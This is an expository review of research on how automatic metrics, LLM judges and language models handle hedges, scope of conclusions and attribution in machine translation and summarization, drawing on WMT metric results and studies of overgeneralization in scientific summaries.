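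WMT's annual evaluation task compares automatic scores with human scores. In 2025 it covered 16 language pairs and 48 automatic measures. Lavie and colleagues report two kinds of agreement.

At the system level, an automatic measure does well if it ranks translation systems as people do. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value, h, for one system being better than the other, and the same test on the automatic scores gives m. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average of 1 − |h − m| over all pairs. If h is 0.02 and m is 0.30, the pair contributes 0.72. At the segment level, the measure does well if it orders different translations of the same passage as the annotators did.

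The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The last column leaves out translation systems whose developers may have tuned them to score well on automatic metrics.

| Measure | Type | System level | Segment level | System level, without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.834 |
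| YiSi-1 | Similarity of word meanings | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.789 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 | 0.495 |

The LLM judges were best at ranking systems but much worse at ranking individual translations, which is the ability needed to tell whether one article lost its hedges. The organizers were surprised that BLEU and chrF did so well, since learned metrics had beaten both in recent years. They suggest that harder and longer passages, fewer segments and a wider range of languages may have contributed, but they have no firm explanation.

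Tuning explains part of it, because a developer who trains a translation system to maximize its COMET score can raise that score without making the translations better. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed. WMT's organizers had warned that the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which was based on automatic scores, could favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to pick one.

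Reference quality also matters. BLEU's system-level agreement was 0.151 lower in languages with poor references than in languages with good ones. Several LLM-based measures that used no reference did better in the languages with poor references, by up to 0.2.

A statistically significant difference on a metric can also be too small for people to notice. Lavie and colleagues estimate that when two systems differ by 0.87 BLEU points, there is an 80% chance that the difference in BLEU scores is significant. The gap has to reach 3.0 points before there is an 80% chance that human scores also differ significantly.

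The 2026 task covered 21 language pairs and used contrastive ESA scores as the standard, according to WMT (2026). WMT also planned to replace references translated from scratch with machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected. This could make any measure that relies on references less reliable. If the machine draft drops "may" and the editor misses the omission, the reference lacks the hedge, and a faithful translation may score worse than one that also drops it.

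The organizers' report on the results appeared in October 2026. Its title, as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on translation models, includes the conclusion "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". WMT's planned baselines included commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, so users may not need the largest judges. But whatever a judge's size, its agreement with overall scores doesn't show that it detects hedges.

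### Accuracy against fluency

A single score has to combine accuracy and fluency, but the more accurate of two translation systems is often the less fluent one. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, separated accuracy errors from fluency errors in five sets of MQM annotations and ranked the systems by each type. The two rankings disagreed on 26% to 33% of pairs of systems, and no single score can agree with both rankings on such a pair.

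When the accuracy and fluency rankings of a pair of translations disagreed, most metrics matched the accuracy ranking more often. A large version of CometKiwi did so for 78% of these pairs, BLEU for 71%, COMET-22 for 67% and MetricX-24 for 64%. The total MQM score did so for 86%. Two measures matched the fluency ranking more often. FluencyX, which the researchers trained only on fluency errors, agreed with the accuracy ranking for 22% of the pairs, and a measure based on the probability that the language model Gemma 3 assigned to the translation did so for 38%. Neither uses the source text, so both mainly measure whether the translation reads naturally.

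A metric that favours accuracy over fluency is useful for studying meaning drift, but it can still be unreliable. When one system was both more accurate and more fluent than another, BLEU scored it higher only 74% of the time, compared with 94% for MetricX-24. A metric can also track accuracy well yet be insensitive to changes in hedging, because these account for few of the accuracy errors.

Shayegh and colleagues also found that the choice of translation systems affects which metric ranks highest. The systems in the WMT data differed more in accuracy than in fluency, which favours metrics that give more weight to accuracy. To balance this, they assembled artificial systems from the existing translations. The first system got the most accurate translation of every segment, the second got the next most accurate, and so on. They built another set in the same way by fluency. On this balanced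 test, the large CometKiwi fell from first to seventh of 13 metrics, and a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained rose from seventh to third. A metric's rank is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on other texts.

### Finding individual errors

Software that marks errors could in principle show where a translation dropped a hedge. At WMT 2025, the entry with the highest overall character F1 was GemSpanEval, a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on older MQM annotations, which scored 13.5%. A second human annotator scored 47.5% against the first.

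That gap overstates how well people agree on small errors. The human average includes languages such as Maasai, where annotators agreed easily because they often marked the whole output as wrong. For English–Japanese, the second annotator scored only 12.0%, and the best entry in the contest scored 10.1%. Still, GemSpanEval covered only about 11% of the text that the first annotators marked. Another entry, from the team AIP, used OpenAI's reasoning models and covered about 20%, but less than 10% of what it marked matched the annotators' marks.

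Critical-error detection looks for translations that are unsafe to use. Lavie and colleagues tested it on translations with an ESA score below 10 out of 100, many of them in the wrong dialect or script. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the test data, which inflates the results. For English–Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and COMET-22 42%. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 reached 84%, but Sentinel-src reached 76% without using the translations at all, because so many of them were bad.

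A translation that goes wrong halfway through is harder to catch. Lavie and colleagues describe CoDrift, a test set of translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. The automatic metrics CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores.

In 2026 WMT added the opposite task, finding segments with no errors that a user could publish without a human check. It scores the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

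MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of error-free segments the software approves, and TN is the number of faulty segments it rejects. FP is the number of faulty segments it approves, and FN is the number of error-free segments it rejects. Suppose 90 of 100 segments are error-free, and the software approves 86 of them along with 8 of the 10 faulty ones. It is right 88% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.20 because it misses most of the faulty segments.

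Garland and Berger tuned their judge on older data in which a segment counted as "error-free" if it had an ESA score of at least 85 and no marked errors. When two people had annotated a segment, it was enough for one of them to have marked no errors. Annotators miss many errors on a first pass, so some of the "error-free" segments probably contain changed hedges.

### Bias in LLM judges

Scoring more text reduces random error in a judge's scores but leaves any systematic error in place. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, showed this with GEMBA, an LLM judge from 2023, and six sets of WMT data. They treated the average human scores on each full set as the truth, drew repeated samples and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. Such intervals should contain the true difference 95% of the time, but those based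 on GEMBA's scores alone contained it about 30% of the time. They were narrow because GEMBA had scored many segments, but its systematic error often shifted them away from the true difference. Newer judges may be less biased, but users need human scores to check this.

Gao and colleagues recommend using a small number of human scores to correct a large number of automatic ones:

estimated difference = λA + (H − λa)

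A is the average difference between the two systems' automatic scores on the segments that people have not scored. On the segments that people have scored, H is the average difference between the systems' human scores, and a is the average difference between their automatic scores. The weight λ depends on how closely the automatic and human differences correlate. Suppose one system's automatic scores average 3 points higher on 800 segments that people have not scored. On 80 segments that people have scored, its automatic scores average 3.5 points higher, but its human scores average only 1.5 points higher. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate of its lead is 3 + (1.5 − 3.5), or 1 point.

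With this correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. When unchecked segments are plentiful, the share of human work saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter. The correction adjusts the estimate to match the human scores, so it can't account for errors that the annotators also missed.

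Some biases depend on content. GAMBIT+, another test set that Lavie and colleagues describe, pairs translations that differ only in the gender they give a person whose gender the source does not specify. A fair measure would score them almost equally. All ten measures in the analysis gave significantly different scores to the masculine and feminine versions, and most favoured the masculine one overall. The normalized gap ranged from under 4% to more than 100%. UvA-MT had the largest gap. It scores a translation by the probability that a Gemma model assigns to it, so it favours wording that the model is likely to produce. Using judges from other model families, as Park and colleagues did for rewritten news, reduces that risk.

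### Testing for a changed hedge or attribution

Of these measures, the most promising for hedges are entailment in both directions and an LLM judge asked a specific question, such as Belem and colleagues' question of which of two texts sounds more certain. For attribution, the judge should state who makes each claim in the source and in the output, so that software or a person can compare the answers. Splitting the text into claims also works if each claim stays labelled with its speaker. A hedge count is a quick first check on a large collection in one language. Word overlap is unsuitable. A general score from COMET, MetricX or an LLM judge may fall when a hedge disappears, but it won't show why.

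These expectations come from how the measures work, so they need testing. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) is a good model for such tests. The researchers planted particular errors in good translations and also made acceptable changes, such as formatting names differently. Every metric scored the original translation higher than a scrambled or unrelated one, and nearly all tolerated the acceptable changes. But the metrics missed smaller changes of meaning, such as wrong tenses and wrong titles, and none was reliable for every type of error.

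A test for hedges could use sets of three sentences: a source, a faithful paraphrase and an altered version in which only the hedge has changed. A measure passes if it scores the faithful paraphrase higher than the altered version. ROUGE-1 fails on the fever sentence, scoring the faithful paraphrase 0.692 and the altered version 0.857. The altered versions should include added hedges as well as dropped ones, because otherwise a measure that favors cautious wording would do well. The same design works for attribution if the faithful paraphrase uses "according to the researchers" and the altered version either removes "researchers said" or replaces "researchers" with "the manufacturer".

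For translations, native speakers would have to confirm that the faithful version conveys about the same confidence as the source. The test should also report results for each type of change separately. Otherwise, a measure that catches every wrong speaker but no dropped hedges would get the same average as one that catches half of each.

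## Experiments on summaries

The largest experiment on widened scope is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). It collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and used human coders instead of automatic measures to check whether the summaries stated conclusions more broadly than their sources did.

### Coding the conclusions

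The models summarized 200 abstracts. Half came from four general medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and half from journals that cover several fields, such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. Experts had already summarized the same articles for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*, so the models' summaries could be compared directly with human ones.

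Coders looked for three kinds of conclusion in the sentences that reported results. A generic conclusion describes a whole category in the present tense without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense conclusion uses a verb such as "shortens" instead of "shortened". An action-guiding conclusion recommends something. Coders classed a text as "generalized" if it contained at least one of these and "restricted" if it contained none.

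One of the published pairs concerns an operation that reroutes blood through a vein in patients with badly blocked leg arteries. According to the abstract, the operation "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional option left. In DeepSeek's summary, it "is a safe and effective treatment option" for them. Adding "effective" matters more here than changing the past tense to the present, because surgeons can complete an operation successfully without helping the patient.

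Peters and Chin-Yee had two people code the texts. A third person, who did not know which texts came from a model, recoded 100 of the texts. Agreement was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, probably because a verb's tense is easier to recognize than an error of meaning.

### How often the models broadened a conclusion

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained a generalized conclusion. The "step by step" prompt included "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the accuracy prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

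| Model | Access | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Programming interface | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Programming interface | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Programming interface | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | Programming interface | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | Chat | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Chat | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Programming interface | 89 | 76 | 93 |
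| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Chat | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The main results are odds ratios. If p is the share of texts with a generalized conclusion, the odds are p / (1 − p). The odds are 0.25 for the medical abstracts and 1.86 for ChatGPT-4o's summaries under the plain request, so the raw odds ratio is 7.4. Peters and Chin-Yee's regression, which also accounts for prompt, temperature and repeated testing, gave an odds ratio of 9 for ChatGPT-4o, 39 for LLaMA 3.3, about 2.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, and 2 for all models together.

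GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The paper lists ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that did, but its p-value of 0.047 is above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the paper sets for this analysis.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened conclusions, though much less often than ChatGPT-4o or LLaMA 3.3. Under the plain request, it introduced a generalized conclusion in 22 summaries of restricted abstracts and removed one in only 2. If the model were equally likely to broaden and to narrow a conclusion, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

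For the full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper overstates this as "nearly five times more likely", because odds grow faster than probabilities. If 30% of the expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little more than twice the rate. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Claude.

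### Tense and meaning

The headline figures are close to a count of the texts that state a result in the present tense. A generic conclusion is in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, so nearly every generalized text contains a present-tense result. For the four older models, the paper breaks its figures down by type. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract equals the number that changed the past tense to the present.

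Changing the past tense to the present sometimes changes the meaning very little. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one type of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine did. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Most readers would draw the same conclusion from both, and "suggest" keeps some caution. House style also affects the scores. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from the other journals. Editors of leading medical journals often prefer the past tense, so a model that uses the present scores badly even when it interprets the study correctly.

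In other pairs, a more serious change accompanies the change of tense, but the coding does not record it. According to one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes among women with a history of gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The new wording turns an association into a cause, but the table of examples lists the pair only as a change of tense.

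In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the experiment measures fidelity to wording and does not show that readers come away with a distorted view of the evidence. He points out that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, whereas people expect some interpretation in a summary. Authors also generalize freely in their discussion sections. Without a rule for telling a reasonable inference from an exaggeration, every departure from the abstract counts as an error.

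Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and they acknowledge that generalizing is often legitimate and useful. They chose the source as the standard because a user who asks only for a summary has not asked for inferences. The original researchers may also have left out a recommendation because they thought the evidence was too weak.

That is a good reason to count the changes as unfaithful, and it applies beyond abstracts. When the models summarized full articles, including the discussion sections, their odds of a generalized conclusion were still 6.72 times those of the articles. But Grawitch is right that the percentages aren't rates of misleading summaries, because they count the coffee summary and the summary of the leg operation equally, though only one of them could plausibly mislead a doctor.

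### Are newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models generally overgeneralize more than older ones, and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* called the newest models "especially guilty". The odds ratios make this trend look stronger than it is. The older models' ratios draw on all 200 abstracts, many of which were already generalized, so summaries could not broaden them much. The newer models summarized only the medical abstracts. On the medical abstracts, under the plain request, the raw odds ratio is 4.0 for GPT-4 Turbo and 3.4 for the newer DeepSeek.

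Under the plain request, the four older models generalized the conclusion in an average of 38.5 out of 100 summaries, compared with 52 for the six newer models. Most of this difference comes from ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Without them, the newer models' average falls to 39.5.

Part of the apparent difference between generations may also come from the use of chat products. The older models in the table ran through a programming interface at a known temperature. Five of the six newer models ran in chat products, whose makers can choose the temperature and add instructions that users don't see. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the full articles both ways. Its odds ratio relative to the expert summaries was about 2.1 through the programming interface and between 3.2 and 6.5 in three rounds through ChatGPT. Chat products can't explain the rise in LLaMA's count from 51 to 89, since both versions ran through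 a programming interface. Claude's count also rose with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40.

Results from later models show no simple trend. Grawitch tried the three prompts on only one article, the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broadened conclusions did not reliably appear. Belem and colleagues, who measured changes in certainty rather than scope, compared how smaller and larger models rewrote findings as news. Opus 4.7, the largest Claude model they tested, changed the certainty of 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the small Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version, and both changed the certainty of about 45% of findings.

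Belem and colleagues also gave models whole documents. Across 500 academic abstracts, five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched with their sources, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Nobody has checked the document-level scores against human judgments as thoroughly as the single-sentence scores.

The reason models strengthen claims is still uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect training from human feedback, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models treat generic statements as more credible than people do. Belem and colleagues tested whether a model strengthens the claims it already treats as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

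### Human summaries against five models from 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models now summarize as well as people. It compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 with human writers on five collections that already had human summaries: Chinese novels, research papers rewritten as science news, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three annotators read the human summary and the five machine summaries without labels, rated each from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and ranked all six.

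The annotators ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries also scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness. But GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of fluency. A single overall score can hide this trade-off, as it can for translations. Agreement between annotators was good, partly because the researchers removed people whose ratings diverged from the others'.

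The models might have seen the published human summaries during training. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools. With these, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five collections. The human lead in faithfulness was also larger for longer research papers, at 0.26 points for the shortest third and 0.57 for the longest.

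The researchers then used four automatic methods that split summaries into small claims and check each one. The table gives the average share of supported claims when only the source document counts as evidence.

| Collection | Human summaries | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Science news | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| Groups of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Academic talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
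| EU laws | 0.850 | 0.787 |

For science news, the ranking was reversed, and all five models scored higher than the human writers. Journalists explaining a paper to the public add background that the paper takes for granted, and a check against the source alone counts that background as unsupported. When Liu and colleagues also allowed evidence from the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models' in science news as well. GPT-5.4 did the checking, which could have favoured its own summaries, but they still scored below the human ones.

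The two rankings measure different things. By the strict definition of faithfulness, the models' science summaries were more faithful than the human ones, but the human summaries were more factual. The annotators rated the human science summaries as more faithful even though more of their claims lacked support in the source, so they seem to have accepted the added background.

Mistakes in the 2026 models' summaries can be small and specific. Liu and colleagues gave the five models their own unpublished paper and asked for an abstract. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, but the paper reported that GPT had. Claude counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Outright contradictions are rarer. *SciZoom* (2026), which had models condense scientific papers to several lengths, found contradictions in at most 0.4% of comparisons between the versions.

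Unsupported claims were the main problem in summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness). The average score was 1.55 for unsupported claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy, which mostly concerned numerical results. Because there was only one annotator and so few texts, the order of the problems is more informative than the scores.

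### Prompts and temperature

Asking for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, nearly doubling the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall. The accuracy prompt's effect varied greatly by model. DeepSeek's count of generalized conclusions rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

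Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant and then being unable to stop, but they say the idea is untested. Another possible explanation is length. A text counts as "generalized" if it states even one result in the present tense, so a prompt that leads a model to write more also gives it more chances to do so. The regression does not control for summary length.

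More specific instructions worked better for Belem and colleagues, who added three to a basic request, telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. With all three, the share of outputs whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from raising certainty more often than they lowered it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers address scope in a similar way, by quietly adding an instruction to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this.

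Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. A model gives every possible next token a score z, and the probability of choosing token i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "shortens", with a score of 2, and "shortened", with a score of 1. The model writes "shortens" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 81% of the time at T = 0.7. At T = 0 it always picks the higher-scoring token.

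Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found the opposite effect on certainty, which the five models distorted 9% to 20% more at temperature 0, mostly by raising it. Under the formula, these results could both be right, because a low temperature makes a model's most probable wording more frequent. This helps if that wording is the past-tense "shortened" and hurts if it is the present-tense "shortens". The best setting may therefore differ between models and tasks.

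Changing the temperature or the prompt made little difference for the 2026 models. Liu and colleagues repeated their human evaluation on 120 sources, and annotators preferred the human summaries for faithfulness 68% of the time at temperature 0 and 69% at 0.3 and 0.7. A one-sentence prompt raised this figure to 74%, and having each model check and revise its own draft lowered it to 64%.

### Overstatement by people

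A summary can follow an abstract exactly and still overstate the study. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the language model GPT-OSS 120B to read full articles from eight journals and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each article claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Between 193 and 2,955 articles per journal had all three scores. In six journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, scores for the three sections differed little.

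Paywalls and copyright often leave an AI system with only the abstract, without access to the more careful version. Peters and Chin-Yee's main comparison can't detect this overstatement, because it treats the abstract as correct. Thelwall's result also complicates Grawitch's defence of the models. In most of these journals, discussions stated the main result less firmly than abstracts did, though they may range more widely, as Grawitch argues. The evidence comes from one publisher and one AI rater. Thelwall made no comparison with human readers because he wanted to know how strong the claims look to a language model.

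Press officers and journalists also exaggerate. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. News stories were more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, examined press releases about studies that had found only a correlation. In 2014, 28% of them overstated the evidence for causation, compared with 13% in 2015, after publicity about the first study. The confidence intervals overlap (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%), so the improvement may be due to chance.

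These rates are not directly comparable with Peters and Chin-Yee's, because turning a correlation into a cause is a more serious change than most changes of tense. In a closer comparison, Belem and colleagues applied their measure of certainty to news texts people had written about the same scientific findings. The certainty had changed in 24% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news rewrites. The gap is large, although the journalists may have had other information and aims.

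A press release from Peters's university, Utrecht, also overstated Peters and Chin-Yee's own findings. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported that language models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The paper found broader conclusions but expressly did not judge whether they were justified. The 73% figure was the worst result in the experiment, from LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt.

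### Opinions that become facts

None of these experiments on scientific texts counted lost attributions separately. Lost attributions matter more in news and politics, and Park and colleagues found that they are common in machine summaries of news articles. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found the same problem in tools that answer questions about a reporter's documents. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents in its answers. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

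Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Few errors involved invented names or numbers. More often, a tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an undisputed fact about TikTok, or repeated a quoted person's worries as its own assertion. Some answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. The tools also made confident remarks about the documents that had no basis in the text, for instance that an article was "written for a general audience".

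One researcher annotated all the answers, and the sample is too small for precise rates. The three tools also handle documents differently, so NotebookLM's advantage may come from its citations, its underlying model or the way it selects passages. For a reporter, these errors are harder to catch than a wrong name, because a search of the documents finds the senator's statement and seems to confirm the answer.

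## Experiments on translation, in one pass and in many

A translation, unlike a summary, should keep every claim. Between languages with plenty of training data, the leading systems now do this so well that ordinary test sentences often don't show which system is better. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English remark in WMT's 2026 data, apparently about a racehorse, that he had been "travelling beautifully". Human evaluators gave GPT-5.6 Sol's Czech translation 100% and a human translator's 90%. They gave Google Translate's version, which used the verb for going on a journey, 70%, but an automatic metric rated it highest of the four translations.

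The benchmark's organizers asked contributors for inputs that leading models mistranslate. The first release has 3,456 of them in 109 languages. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although only men can hold that record. Each input comes with a written rule describing the mistake to look for, because an LLM judge that would have made the same mistake might otherwise accept the translation. Since contributors looked for failures, the results show where models are weak but not how often a typical user encounters an error.

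### Negation, hedges and reported speech

Researchers have tested directly whether translation preserves negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, six small open models translated 216 sentences, each in an affirmative and a negated version, between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models preserved whether the main clause was affirmative or negative at least 97% of the time when translating from English and at least 93% of the time when translating into English.

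Some apparent failures were harmless. In a separate set of short sentences, a program flagged 49 of 600 translations of negated Chinese sentences for lacking words such as "not". In 44 of the 49, the model had expressed the negation with an opposite, such as "unclear" or "dissatisfied".

The experimenters also looked for negation inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h, which it updates layer by layer. The experimenters took N = 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in the negation and averaged the difference between their representations:

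d = (1/N) Σ (h_negated − h_affirmative)

They then added a multiple of d to the model's numbers while it was translating an affirmative sentence, and the translation was usually negated. Subtracting it usually removed a negation. The d they calculated from English sentences also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese ones. In three of the six models, adding it produced a negation in at least 93% of cases, and subtracting it removed one in at least 88%. Random changes of the same size never added a negation in the typical run and seldom removed one. These models therefore seem to represent "not" with a signal that is largely shared across languages, which may be why translation preserves negation so reliably.

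The test covers only simple negation. It excludes "never" and "nothing", sentences with more than one reading, and verbs such as "think", "believe" and "seem", which writers use to hedge and attribute claims. "The researchers don't think the drug works" usually means that they think it doesn't, so a translator has to decide where to put the "not".

There seems to be no equivalent figure for hedges, modal verbs or reported speech in translation. Many of the short English sentences in the negation test contain "can", "will" or "should", but translations are scored only on whether they preserve the negation, so one that turned "should not" into "will not" would count as a success. WMT's evaluations don't provide a figure either, because annotators have no separate label for a missing "may". Belem and colleagues found frequent changes of certainty in paraphrases and news items, but those tasks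 encourage more rewording than translation does, so the rates may not apply to translation.

The closest evidence is about how grammar marks the source of information, and it doesn't involve translation either. Karakaş and Şimşek asked ten language models to fill in the last word of Turkish sentences that cite a trustworthy or a doubtful source, much the same task they gave native speakers. The ending -DI is typical of witnessed events, and -mIş marks hearsay and inference. The table gives the share of -DI among the completions that used either ending.

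| Who completed the sentence | Trustworthy source | Doubtful source |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 67.7% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to use the past tense | 97.9% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for Turkish | 98.8% | 91.9% |
| Orbita v0.1 | 67.5% | 81.5% |

Both Gemma models shifted in the same direction as the native speakers, and Orbita shifted the other way. When asked simply to fill the gap, most of the other models showed no reliable difference, two used only -DI, and one never produced a usable answer.

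The Gemma models' general preference for -DI, the ending for witnessed events, is more worrying than the size of their shift. They used -DI in more than four out of five completions based on a doubtful source, while native speakers used it in about half. A model that did the same when translating gossip into Turkish would make it sound more certain than the source. But a translator has a complete source sentence to follow, and most of the ten models were small ones trained or tuned for Turkish, so the result may not apply to leading translation systems. The comparison with native speakers is also approximate, because the models saw 200 items and the speakers saw only 40 of them.

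### A benchmark with hallucination rates above 33%

Reported hallucination rates in translation look much worse than the results for negation. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on translation from English into 11 widely used languages. Sixteen hallucinated in 33% to 58% of their translations, and ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO-7B did so in 84%.

These rates depend on how the researchers, from Tianjin University and Alibaba, chose the test sentences. They began with about 4 million sentence pairs from WMT material and a large collection of web text. Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each translated every English sentence, which gave about 16 million translations. Three LLM judges checked these for hallucinations, and professional linguists reviewed the translations that at least two judges flagged. The linguists confirmed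 hallucinations in 5,435 translations, and the benchmark consists only of the source sentences for those translations.

The researchers kept about one translation in 3,000, then had the 17 models translate the sentences on which a model had already failed. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had a 33% hallucination rate on these sentences, roughly a thousand times the rate of confirmed hallucinations in the original 16 million translations. The true original rate is probably somewhat higher than one in 3,000, since the judges must have missed some. Even at its highest, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, the rate in the unselected data was about 0.24%. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

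The benchmark counts four types of hallucination: text left untranslated, output in the wrong language, endless repetition and invented additions. Several of these would not mislead a reader. Wrong-language output, which most readers would notice at once, made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations and 67% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Additions are more dangerous, and they made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's. In one example, an English writer mentioned getting a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation added that the writer had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

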